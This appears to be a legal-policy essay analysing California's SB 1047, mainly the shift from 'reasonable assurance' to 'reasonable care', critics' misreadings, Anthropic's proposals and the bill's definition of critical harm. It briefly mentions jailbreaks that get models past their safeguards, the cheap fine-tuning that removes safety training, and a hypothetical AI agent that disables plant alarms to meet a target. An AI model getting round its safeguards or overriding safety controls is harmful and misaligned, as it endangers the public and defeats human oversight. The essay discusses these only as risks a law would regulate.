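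The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on July 2, Foley & Lardner reported. The July 3 text kept "reasonable assurance" and the line about certainty. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm opposed to the bill, quoted both in an August 2 letter to Wiener.

### The same phrase in auditing, nuclear and water law

Mowshowitz was right that the phrase has a history in "other law". American auditing standards require an auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether through error or fraud. Under the standards, this is a high but not absolute level of assurance, because auditors work from samples and a careful fraudster can forge evidence. Securities law separately requires public companies to keep accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances", for example that employees spend money only as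 management has authorized. In 1988, Congress defined "reasonable assurances" as the degree of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs".

In nuclear licensing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find reasonable assurance that a reactor can operate without endangering public health and safety. Its predecessor let a company start building an experimental reactor in Michigan while important safety questions were unresolved, and labor unions sued. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the agency still had to make a full safety finding before the reactor could run. In 2009, in a dispute over renewing the license of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commission refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95% confidence or any other percentage.

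In water law, "reasonable assurance" describes a prediction about pollution. Anyone who needs a federal license for a project, such as a dam, that may discharge into a river must first get a certification from the state. From 1971 to 2020, federal regulations required the state to find "a reasonable assurance" that the activity would not violate water quality standards.

In each of these fields, somebody must be confident about a result, such as accurate accounts, a safe reactor or a clean river. Reasonable care describes conduct, so a surgeon can take reasonable care in an operation that nobody could be confident would succeed. The two ideas overlap in practice, because people judge an auditor's assurance largely by whether the auditor did the work properly. An auditor who followed the standards but missed an ingenious fraud has not broken a promise, because reasonable assurance does not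 guarantee that the accounts are right.

Under the nuclear and water rules, a public agency makes the judgment before the activity goes ahead. SB 1047 left that judgment to the developer, and the Attorney General could challenge it in court.

### "Guarantee", "prove" and "every possible use"

Several opponents described the standard as if the word "reasonable" were missing. In June, International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) warned that the limited duty exemption would require developers "to guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training. The exemption was in the bill only until June 20, so the letter appears to describe the May 16 or June 5 text. Neither version required developers to give a guarantee or to seek the exemption. An undated page, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, is closer to the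 bill's wording but more misleading. It says a developer must affirm that its model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close" to one. The quoted words are from the June 5 text, but the page omits the words just before them, which required the developer only to "provide reasonable assurance" of this.

Researchers and alumni at Caltech also signed a letter against the bill. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection of arguments against the bill, quotes their complaint about "burdensome and unrealistic regulations on AI development". According to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which the think tank Brookings published two days before the veto, the researchers called the degree of confidence demanded of developers "virtually impossible" at a time when the bill required reasonable assurance. The letter therefore dates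 from between June 5 and August 19.

Brookings agreed with the researchers that nobody could prove every possible use of a model safe, but objected that the bill did not require such proof, since its text expressly disclaimed both full and practical certainty. Brookings was right about the wording. The disclaimer had been in the bill since June 5, and even the stricter February phrase had included "reasonably".

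Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, raised a different objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to readers of his newsletter. He attacked the "hazardous capability" definition, which might make developers liable if someone used their models to cause, say, $500 million in damage. He wrote that it was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure" that nobody would do this. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

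Ng wrote after the Senate's vote on May 21. The June 20 text no longer contained the definition, so he either wrote before he could have seen that text or did not take account of it. When Fortune (2024) quoted him on July 15 as saying the bill was not a sensible proposal, the term had been gone for more than three weeks. The motor analogy did not fit the earlier text either, because it describes strict liability for whatever customers do, whereas the bill penalized developers for failing to take the required precautions.

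Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* addressed the July text, though not very accurately. It said that the July amendments added the $100 million threshold and did "little else", but the threshold dated from June 5. It also objected that developers would risk criminal liability by signing a forward-looking statement about critical harms that covered "infinite time and application scope". In the June 20 text, the certifying officer gave an assessment of the harms the model might reasonably cause and of the risk that the protocol would not prevent them. The company had to repeat this every year, which would be pointless if the first certification covered all time.

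Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument about the same certificate. The firm accepted that perjury requires willful conduct, but predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. But it wrongly suggested that developers would have to certify the risks before a product went on sale. Both the June 20 text and the enrolled bill required the first certification within 30 days after release.

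The California Chamber of Commerce, the bill's best-resourced opponent, gave the most outdated reading. On August 9, it told its members that the bill required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener had renamed the determination and made it clearly optional in April, and the Assembly had removed it in June, after quoting the Chamber's letter.

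### Could a developer be reasonably assured?

Brookings's rebuttal leaves a harder problem, because a standard can require much less than certainty and still be unattainable. Developers of frontier models had much less to rely on than auditors, who have accounting rules and sampling methods, or reactor designers, who have engineering codes and decades of operating records. Brookings itself acknowledged that it is difficult to elicit all of a language model's abilities and that good practice for doing so was still developing. When testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right approach.

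Several opponents made this point without misquoting the bill. Andreessen Horowitz complained of a "lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks" and wrote that the bill gave no guidance on what reasonable assurance meant short of certainty. CalChamber quoted academic researchers, most of them from the University of California, on the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". In an August 7 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren objected to requirements that lacked "a sound evidentiary basis".

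One answer is that reasonable assurance depends on the methods available. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post defending the bill, conceded that nobody could literally prove an AI safe but said the phrase meant "you jumped through the right number of hoops". This probably referred to the kind of testing that leading companies already did. The June 20 text gives this reading some support. It directed the new Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions that accounted for how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies, and how carefully the developer had measured risks given the "state-of-the-art". Andreessen Horowitz overlooked this provision when it complained about missing guidance. But the instructions did not exist yet, and the Judicial Council could decline to adopt them.

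On that reading, reasonable assurance comes close to reasonable care, since a developer that ran the best available tests would satisfy both. The words also allow a stricter reading, under which the evidence must justify confidence. If the best available tests could not justify it, a developer that had done everything possible would still be in violation, and could comply only by not training the model. The disclaimer about certainty is consistent with both readings. Even Brookings, which defended the bill, thought the phrase "likely required a higher standard" than reasonable care.

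The criticism was strongest for models with published weights. The June 20 text made the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of the computation used to train the smallest covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could vouch for a model after that much fine-tuning by others. Its staff cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behavior. The staff warned that these figures might be unreliable, but they imply that the fine-tuning text could be as little as about one 65-millionth of the original training data.

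Ng had pointed out that there was no known defense against fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. Brookings reported that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that kept its model on its own servers could rely on monitoring and access controls for part of its assurance, but one that published the weights would have to rely almost entirely on the model being unable to cause a critical harm, even after a stranger had retrained it. The Caltech researchers' "virtually impossible" may have been close to the truth for a powerful open model, though not because the bill demanded proof.

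Critics continued to object that the science was immature after "reasonable assurance" was replaced. On August 19, the day the Assembly printed the "reasonable care" wording, the House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that many leading companies had already agreed to do such testing. This reply is a good argument for requiring testing, but a weaker one for requiring that the tests succeed in providing assurance.

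### Weil's opposite complaint

Weil thought the immaturity of the science made the bill too lenient. He was writing in May about the spring text, but the June and July versions kept the phrase he objected to, so his criticism of the protocol clause still applied. If a model caused a catastrophe, the Attorney General would have to prove that the developer's plan had failed to provide reasonable assurance. Weil expected this to be "extraordinarily difficult" when nobody had yet thought of a better plan. In that case, the developer would have taken every precaution known at the time, and the victims would bear the loss.

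He proposed making developers strictly liable for harms that arise from the unpredictability of these systems. He answered the objection that this would deter innovation by arguing that a model whose benefits to society exceed its costs should still be profitable. But such a model could be unprofitable if its developer pays for all of the harm and captures only part of the benefit. A model that speeds up research at thousands of universities, for example, may create far more value than its developer can charge for.

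Weil based his proposal on an existing doctrine, strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies it to uncommon activities that foreseeably remain very dangerous to people or property "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Training a frontier model is certainly uncommon. Among the harms the bill covers, the words "all actors" suit cases where a model causes damage on its own despite everyone's precautions, but they suit a terrorist's use of a model much less well, because the terrorist is also an actor and is not exercising reasonable care.

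Weil also recognized that strict liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A developer worth $2 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one. He therefore wanted developers of hazardous models to carry liability insurance, which would also force them to convince an insurer that their precautions were adequate. For risks too large to insure, he wanted courts to award punitive damages in smaller incidents that suggested a catastrophe had been reasonably likely. He thought civil penalties should depend on the danger a model posed rather than its training cost.

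Wiener had already rejected automatic liability for damage, along with licensing and a right for any member of the public to sue. The June text preserved any claims victims had under other law, so victims would go uncompensated only if those claims also failed.

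## August 2024: the change to "reasonable care"

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on August 15 by 11 votes to 3, according to FastDemocracy, with amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The Assembly printed the new text four days later. Many of the changes followed a letter from Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, which was one of the few companies that expected the bill to apply to them.

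### Anthropic's July letter

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, the committee's chair, on July 23. The company did not support the bill's current text, dated July 3, but promised to support the bill if Wiener made every change it listed. It agreed that developers should have a written safety plan, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work. It objected to the state setting standards for the plan in advance and, before anyone had been harmed, seeking large penalties from companies that fell short.

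Anthropic argued partly from its experience with the Responsible Scaling Policy, its own plan for catastrophic risks. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company thought that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, might be wrong about which precautions worked.

It proposed to rely on deterrence. Companies would write and publish their own plans. Before any harm, the state could act only against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else carried out the attack.

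Ball had asked in February why an AI developer should be liable for misuse when Apple was not liable for crimes committed on a MacBook. Anthropic accepted that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But it argued that developers can train models to refuse to take part in destructive acts, and so have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures to prevent them. It described the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law".

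The letter asked Wiener for a clause making the quality of a company's plan "a factor" in deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the company had exercised reasonable care. It did not ask him to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The letter described the existing test as reasonable assurance that a system "will not cause a catastrophe". This slightly overstated the July text, which required assurance only that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of one.

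### What Wiener accepted

The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), met some of Anthropic's requests in full, some in part and some not at all.

| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Make the plan's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Four factors, three of them about the plan |
| Let companies decide what the plan contains | Companies choose their methods, but the plan must cover listed subjects and meet the reasonable care standard |
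| Limit enforcement before harm to a missing or ignored plan, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Most penalties on developers require harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions do not |
| Drop the Frontier Model Division | Dropped, but the Government Operations Agency issues guidance and audit rules, subject to a new board's approval |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Removed |
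| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a minimum amount of computation |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report a safety incident | 72 hours |

Wiener said the amendments did not "reflect 100% of the changes requested by all stakeholders" but addressed the core concerns of industry leaders, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

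Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the new standard in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody could foresee every potential harm. He said the change clarified the bill's focus on testing and reducing risk, and called reasonable care "the most common standard in existing tort liability". The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* added that developers were already liable for failing to take such care, and that the bill only made the duty clearer.

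Brookings thought politics had also played a part, because the false claim that developers had to prove their models safe probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill. It expected the change to reduce rigor in safety but increase legal certainty, since courts had centuries of precedent on reasonable care.

Wiener applied Anthropic's phrase more broadly than Anthropic had proposed. In its July letter, Anthropic wanted a court to decide, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The amended bill also made reasonable care a duty that began before training, and outside auditors would check every year whether the developer was meeting it.

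### The duties and the four factors

Section 22603 required a developer, before training a model, to write a protocol whose protections would satisfy its "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. "Materially enabling" meant contributing significantly to a harm that someone else carried out. The developer also had to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against such risks. Before releasing the model, it had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards".

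The amendments changed the duty to test in a similar way. In June, the protocol had to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enrolled bill required a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed such a risk. A careful test with an unclear result could satisfy the August wording, although the developer would still have to decide how to respond. Developers also no longer had to specify each test before training, only to record the tests and results before release. Calvin explained that testing is often iterative, so developers may not know at the start which tests they will need.

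Some duties did not mention reasonable care. The developer had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and had to "ensure" that its protocol was "implemented as written". Section 22603(c) prohibited releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

For the duties that did mention it, section 22606(b) listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

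1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. whether the protocol, as written and as carried out, was worse than, as good as or better than the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
4. how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

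The June text had listed similar considerations, but only for the jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division would propose. The August amendments put them in the liability rule itself, so a court would have to treat them as relevant.

The first three factors guard against different ways of gaming the standard. If a court considered only whether a company had followed its plan, the company could protect itself by promising very little. Under the first factor, the court would also judge the plan's quality, and under the third it would compare the plan with competitors' plans. Because the bill required developers to publish redacted copies of their protocols, outsiders could make part of that comparison before any lawsuit.

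Campus Technology reported that the new standard included "elements like adherence to NIST safety standards". NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The enrolled bill only required developers to "consider" NIST's guidance, along with industry best practices and other guidance, and did not include adherence among the four factors. But the bill did not describe that list as complete, so a lawyer could still argue that a careful developer would have followed the guidance.

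### One case under three wordings

Suppose a lab has trained a covered model and is deciding whether to release it. Testers switch off the model's safeguards and have it attack a replica of a power company's network. It breaks into the control system in a few of several hundred attempts. Skilled testers without a covered model never succeed. The lab would offer the model only through its own servers, with filters against misuse. It estimates a 0.2% chance each year that someone would get past the filters and do $1 billion of damage that they could not otherwise have done.

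The lab could also screen every customer who wants help with computer security. This would cost $3 million a year, including lost business, and reduce the chance of an attack to 0.05%.

Under the wording of February to May, the lab would qualify for the exemption only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. It could not, because its own tests had demonstrated the ability. Screening would not help, whatever its cost, because the determination concerned what the model could do even after people removed its safeguards. But the lab would lose only the exemption, and could still release the model with "reasonable safeguards" if no unreasonable risk remained. The price of screening would matter in judging both whether the safeguards were reasonable and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

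"Reasonable assurance" would give two different results, depending on the date of the bill's text. In the California Legislature's June 5 version, it was the test for the exemption, and the lab would probably fail again because it could hardly give that assurance that the model would "not come close" to an ability the model had already shown.

From June 20, the lab's protocol would instead have to provide reasonable assurance that the lab would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The model's dangerous ability alone would no longer determine whether the lab complied. Screening would cost $3 million and reduce the risk by 0.15 percentage points, a reduction worth $1.5 million a year, so the lab could argue that the risk it left by not screening was reasonable.

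It would also need enough evidence to rely on the figures. Suppose the lab's experts think there is a one-in-five chance that the true risk is ten times their estimate, because attackers may find better ways to use the model than the testers did. Running the best tests available would satisfy a lenient reading of "reasonable assurance", but it might not satisfy a strict one, because the lab could be underestimating the risk tenfold. Screening would not remove this doubt, because if the higher figure were right, the risk after screening would still be 0.5% a year, more than twice the lab's original estimate.

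Under "reasonable care", the lab would have to show that it had acted as a careful developer would in the face of that doubt. Its overall estimate of the risk without screening would be

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56% a year.

Screening would cut this by three quarters, to 0.14%. The reduction of 0.42 percentage points would be worth $4.2 million a year, more than the $3 million cost, so a reasonable lab would screen its customers. If it did, and had taken every other worthwhile precaution, it would have a good defense even if an attack happened. If screening cost $6 million, the lab could reasonably skip it on these figures, though its defense would be weaker under the third factor if every comparable developer screened its customers.

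The difference between the last two wordings therefore depends mainly on the quality of the evidence. If the lab could trust its estimate of 0.2%, it could probably decline to buy the screening under either wording. If the evidence were doubtful, the strict reading of "reasonable assurance" might stop the release, while "reasonable care" would require the lab to spend $3 million and then allow the release.

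Under all three wordings, the bill also limited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a lab could not have complied just by adopting the safeguards it chose. A mistake was also more likely to violate this limit than the duty of care. If the true risk was 2%, and a court judged the release by that risk rather than by what the lab could have known, a careful lab might still have violated the bill.

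### "Window dressing" or a lower standard?

Several opponents dismissed the amendments within days of the committee vote. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing" that did not address the real criticisms, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeared to be "more about optics than substance" (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). He thought they would appease a couple of leading AI companies but do little for universities and open-source developers. Both men were apparently responding to the announced changes, before the Assembly had printed the text.

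SC Media also quoted Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asking who would evaluate reasonable care: "A government board?" Under the enrolled bill, a court would decide in a case brought by the Attorney General. The new Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's guidance and audit rules but not rule on whether a company had taken reasonable care.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, which was based on the printed August text, Mowshowitz thought the new wording made a real difference. He called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" and the default in common law, and wrote that nobody would have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm. In his view, the compromise weakened the bill but improved its balance of benefits and drawbacks. He also wrote that "companies get to determine what is reasonable", which is true only initially, when they choose their precautions. As he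 noted in the same discussion, judges and juries ultimately decide what the word means.

The House Science Committee Democrats credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems with the bill.

In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The benefits it listed included deterring harm by clarifying the standard of care. The bill made clear that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and it tied their liability to the quality of their plans, which Anthropic expected to encourage companies to write plans that worked. Anthropic was also pleased that the bill let companies decide the details of their plans. That praise is hard to reconcile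 with what it wrote a year later, when it endorsed SB 53, another California AI bill, and said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the 2024 effort.

The August wording largely removed the risk that, under a strict reading of the July text, a developer could take every known precaution and still be in violation, so "window dressing" is a poor description of the change in the standard. Casado and Wald had a stronger argument about open models, because the bill still required developers to take care about modified copies that they could not control. Brookings expected the bill to hinder open releases to the extent that a jury would find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions.

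The bill's wording made the extent of this duty uncertain. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which was almost certainly the intention. But the enrolled definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million and stayed within the limit on computation. The literal wording therefore excluded the cheap fine-tuning that critics feared most.

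### Ball's fear of strict liability in practice

Ball had hoped Anthropic's letter would produce a workable compromise, but in *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he concluded that it had not. He feared the result would be, "in essence, strict liability" for frontier developers, especially those that published their models.

He had understood Anthropic to be proposing that a company's plan would wholly or largely determine whether it was liable. Under that approach, a developer would be liable if its model caused a critical harm and its plan was weaker than its peers'. He wrote that in the amended bill the plan was only "one of many things" that courts and juries could consider.

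Ball acknowledged that some people disputed his reading of Anthropic's proposal, and Anthropic's letter supports both readings. The letter's outline tied liability to a plan that "falls short of best practices or relevant standards". But in the detailed list of changes, Anthropic asked only that the plan's quality be "a factor", and Wiener adopted that version. The plan also mattered more in the final text than Ball suggested, since three of the four factors concerned its quality, how well the company followed it, and how it compared with others.

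Ball's conclusion does not follow from the fact that the plan was not conclusive. Evidence of a good plan would be no defense under strict liability, but under section 22606(b) it was always relevant to whether the developer had breached its duty of care. Ball was describing a negligence standard under which a developer could not know in advance that its plan would be good enough.

Courts already treat industry custom in much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather reports and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Under California's official jury instruction on custom, jurors may consider common practice, but following it does not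 excuse unreasonable conduct.

The "relevant but not conclusive" wording applied this rule to AI developers. A company could lose even if its plan was as good as its competitors', if all the plans were careless, and could win with a weaker plan if its precautions were reasonable for its own model. Medicine is the main exception, since courts judge doctors largely by what other careful doctors do. The proposal Ball saw in Anthropic's letter would have treated AI developers similarly.

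Such deference makes more sense for an old profession with settled practices than for a few companies still inventing theirs. Anthropic itself had described safety plans as "wet clay" in July. Mowshowitz acknowledged the opposite worry to Ball's, that the industry's usual practice might be far too lax and a jury might accept it as reasonable. Making peer comparison conclusive would have increased that danger.

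Ball's fear is more persuasive as a prediction about juries. Jurors would judge the developer's decisions knowing that a catastrophe had followed, and might find it hard to believe that a careful company would have left the risk in place. The bill also required developers to assess each year the risk that their protocols were insufficient. Ball predicted that people would use such assessments against developers of open models. A company that had described a danger in writing could not easily call it unforeseeable. But the same assessment could help the company under the fourth factor, by showing that it had investigated the risk rigorously and taken it seriously.

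The provisions without the words "reasonable care" support him better than the four factors do. A developer might violate the duty to "ensure" that its protocol was implemented as written if an employee failed to follow it, even if the developer had trained and supervised that employee well. A careful developer might also violate the ban on release in section 22603(c) if courts judged risk with hindsight. The sponsors' summary defined an unreasonable risk as one that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which suggests that courts would judge the risk by what the developer could have known. The bill did not settle the point, and the four factors did not expressly apply to the ban because it did not mention reasonable care.

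Ball also complained that the bill did not account for tradeoffs. Protecting an open model against harmful fine-tuning might make it perform worse, and the bill did not specify how much performance a developer had to sacrifice. None of the four factors explicitly covers cost or the benefits of a model. But the ordinary meaning of reasonable care includes both, and as Mowshowitz pointed out, it "absolutely does balance costs versus benefits". A developer could argue that a safeguard would have ruined the model for legitimate users, but could not be sure how a jury would weigh that loss against a disaster.

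### Could guidance become a rule?

Ball also worried that the state's safety guidelines were "likely to become de facto rules". He thought the Frontier Model Division still existed "in all but name", because its main functions had moved to the Board of Frontier Models. But under the enrolled bill, the Government Operations Agency would write the guidance, subject to the board's approval.

Mowshowitz and the sponsors answered that the guidance was voluntary. Mowshowitz called "shall consider" a weak standard, and read it as letting the guidance influence what was reasonable without requiring anyone to follow it. The bill's text supports them on the formal point, since a developer that considered a recommendation and rejected it for good reasons would not have violated the bill on that ground alone.

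In practice, the guidance could have been hard to ignore. The bill directed the agency to include "more specific components of, or requirements under," the duties in section 22603. After a disaster, a lawyer could have shown a jury that the state had recommended a particular test and the developer had chosen not to run it. The developer might have had a sound reason, but its lawyers would probably have preferred that it run the test.

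In its August letter, Anthropic raised a related worry about audits. The guidance was not binding, but the agency's rules for auditors were, and auditors had to assess compliance with every requirement in section 22603, including reasonable care. Auditors need something definite to check, and official guidance would be an obvious choice, so they might list a company's departure from it as a fault in a published report. Anthropic did not expect the arrangement to cause unnecessary enforcement before harm, but thought the language ambiguous enough to be concerning.

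If the guidance had become rules, however, it would have made the standard more predictable and less like the strict liability Ball feared. A developer that followed the state's detailed advice would have had strong evidence of reasonable care, though not immunity. It might also have had to spend money on precautions its own engineers thought useless, the danger Anthropic had described in July.

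## The final text: what counted as a $500 million "critical harm"

The care that developers owed under the enrolled bill concerned only catastrophes. A developer whose model libeled people or helped students cheat would not have violated it. Section 22602(g) of the California Legislature's final text listed four kinds of "critical harm". Each counted only if a covered model, or a derivative of one, had "caused or materially enabled" it:

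1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them;
3. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be certain crimes if a human did the same;
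4. other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

The weapons category had no dollar threshold. An anthrax attack that killed two people and closed a city center for a year, at a cost of $2 billion, would probably have counted only under the catch-all at the end of the list.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025, instead set a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

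The bill did not define "damage" either, and the word's meaning could have decided many cyberattack cases. Zvi Mowshowitz cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world, as a single incident that seemed to have cost more than $500 million. The outage was an accident rather than an attack, but it shows how quickly such losses add up. Most of them came from canceled flights and lost business, not broken equipment. California negligence law usually denies recovery for purely economic losses, and a court might have read "damage" in the same narrow way, or it might have counted lost business too.

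The autonomous-conduct category covered any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This was broader than the "serious or violent" felonies of the June 20 text, but it left out ordinary accidents. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and destroys $600 million of equipment. A human operator who made the same mistake through ordinary carelessness would have committed no such crime, so the loss would not count. If the agent had disabled the alarms to meet a production target, a court would have had to decide whether a human who did the same would have been reckless. The bill did not specify what knowledge or purpose to attribute to this hypothetical human.

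### How far "comparable severity" could stretch

The catch-all worried some readers more than the rest of the list. In the online comments on Mowshowitz's guide to the bill, one reader imagined Governor Newsom seeing a misleading political image and demanding that the Attorney General shut down the chatbot that made it. Another replied that the bill was very specific about which catastrophes it covered, and that the Attorney General would lose. The first reader then predicted only that the state's nonbinding guidance would start to recommend censoring misinformation.

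The second reader was probably right about the lawsuit. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed. This phrase also required comparable severity, and it is hard to argue that a misleading picture is as severe as a nerve gas attack.

It is less clear whether large-scale fraud would have counted. Another commenter asked about criminals who use cloned voices to steal $500 million. The reply was that a voice-cloning model would cost too little to train for the bill to cover it. That may be true of specialized models, but a general-purpose covered model might clone voices too. The thefts would not be an attack on critical infrastructure, or autonomous conduct, since humans directed them. The Attorney General would have had to argue that they were a grave harm to "public safety and security" and not just a large financial loss.

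### "Precise instructions" and jailbreaks

Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional about the August amendments, objected that people can already "jailbreak" nearly any model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) and get instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. Courts would decide whether the instructions were "precise", which he called "an inherently unpredictable process".

He described providing the instructions as a critical harm in itself. Under the bill, the critical harm was the resulting mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the instructions were only one way of causing it. A jailbroken model that outputs instructions for disabling an electrical substation has caused no critical harm if nobody attacks one, or if the attack costs the utility $2 million.

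A weaker form of his objection still applies after this correction. Developers had to guard against the risk of critical harm, and a model that anyone could jailbreak might pose that risk before any attack. Mowshowitz replied that developers could either find defenses that work or test their models on the assumption that some users will get past the safeguards. He thought people should worry more about catastrophes because no one knew how to stop jailbreaks. His reply is a good answer to the suggestion that the bill asked for something impossible, since a developer could have run such tests in 2024, but it does not clarify what "precise" means.

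The word "precise" excluded some kinds of help, such as a general explanation of how power grids fail, but clearly covered a list of commands for a particular utility's controllers. It is less clear how the clause applied to a model that wrote a working attack program for a person to run, because the model would not have conducted the attack and a program is not quite "instructions for conducting" one. A court would probably have treated the program as at least as bad as instructions, since it would leave the attacker even less to do.

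The weapons category did not require a model to give precise instructions. A model that taught someone microbiology for six months could have materially enabled an attack without providing an exact recipe.

### What an "ordinary person" could find

The bill excluded harms from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gave the example of bioweapon "cookbooks" that anyone could find with a search engine. Calvin explained that the August amendments added the words "ordinary person" so that the exclusion would not cover information that only highly skilled people could get. If a model combined obscure virology papers into a plan for a bioweapon, the resulting harm would still count.

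Many supporters left this qualification out. In *My takes on SB-1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong defending the enrolled bill, leogao (2024) wrote that harms did not count when the model gave information that was publicly accessible anyway. A commenter objected that this misstated the text. The commenter wrote that the "ordinary person" of tort law knows that ice makes roads slippery but not much about computers, so a developer might be liable for passing on material that any programmer could look up.

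Defenders gave two replies. First, they argued that a model might have contributed to the attack if it explained jargon the attacker could not otherwise have followed. A court should then ask whether the attacker could have managed without the model, for example by hiring an unscrupulous expert. Second, they argued that the exclusion depended on what an ordinary person could access, not on what that person already knew, and that ordinary people could already use smaller AI models to explain published science.

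The second reply is closer to the words of the bill, but it is hard to apply to Calvin's example. Many virology papers are free online, and the bill did not specify whether the relevant "information" was the papers or the finished plan. If it was the papers, the exclusion might have protected the model that combined them. If it was the plan, the exclusion might rarely have applied, because a model's answer is almost never an exact copy of something published.

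Improvements in models too small for the bill to cover would also have widened the exclusion, because any information those models could give an ordinary person would have counted as public. Information available only from covered models or copies of them would not have counted, even if anyone could download the copies for free. A developer therefore could not have defended itself by pointing out that a rival's published covered model gave the same answer.

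The commenter who had raised the problem also thought the rule unfair, because a gifted bioengineering teacher could post lectures online without being liable if one viewer out of millions built a weapon, while the maker of an equally good AI tutor could be liable. Another reader replied that a human who personally coached a student through building a weapon would face hard questions too. Neither mentioned that losing the exclusion would not by itself have made a developer liable. The Attorney General would still have had to prove that the developer had violated the bill.

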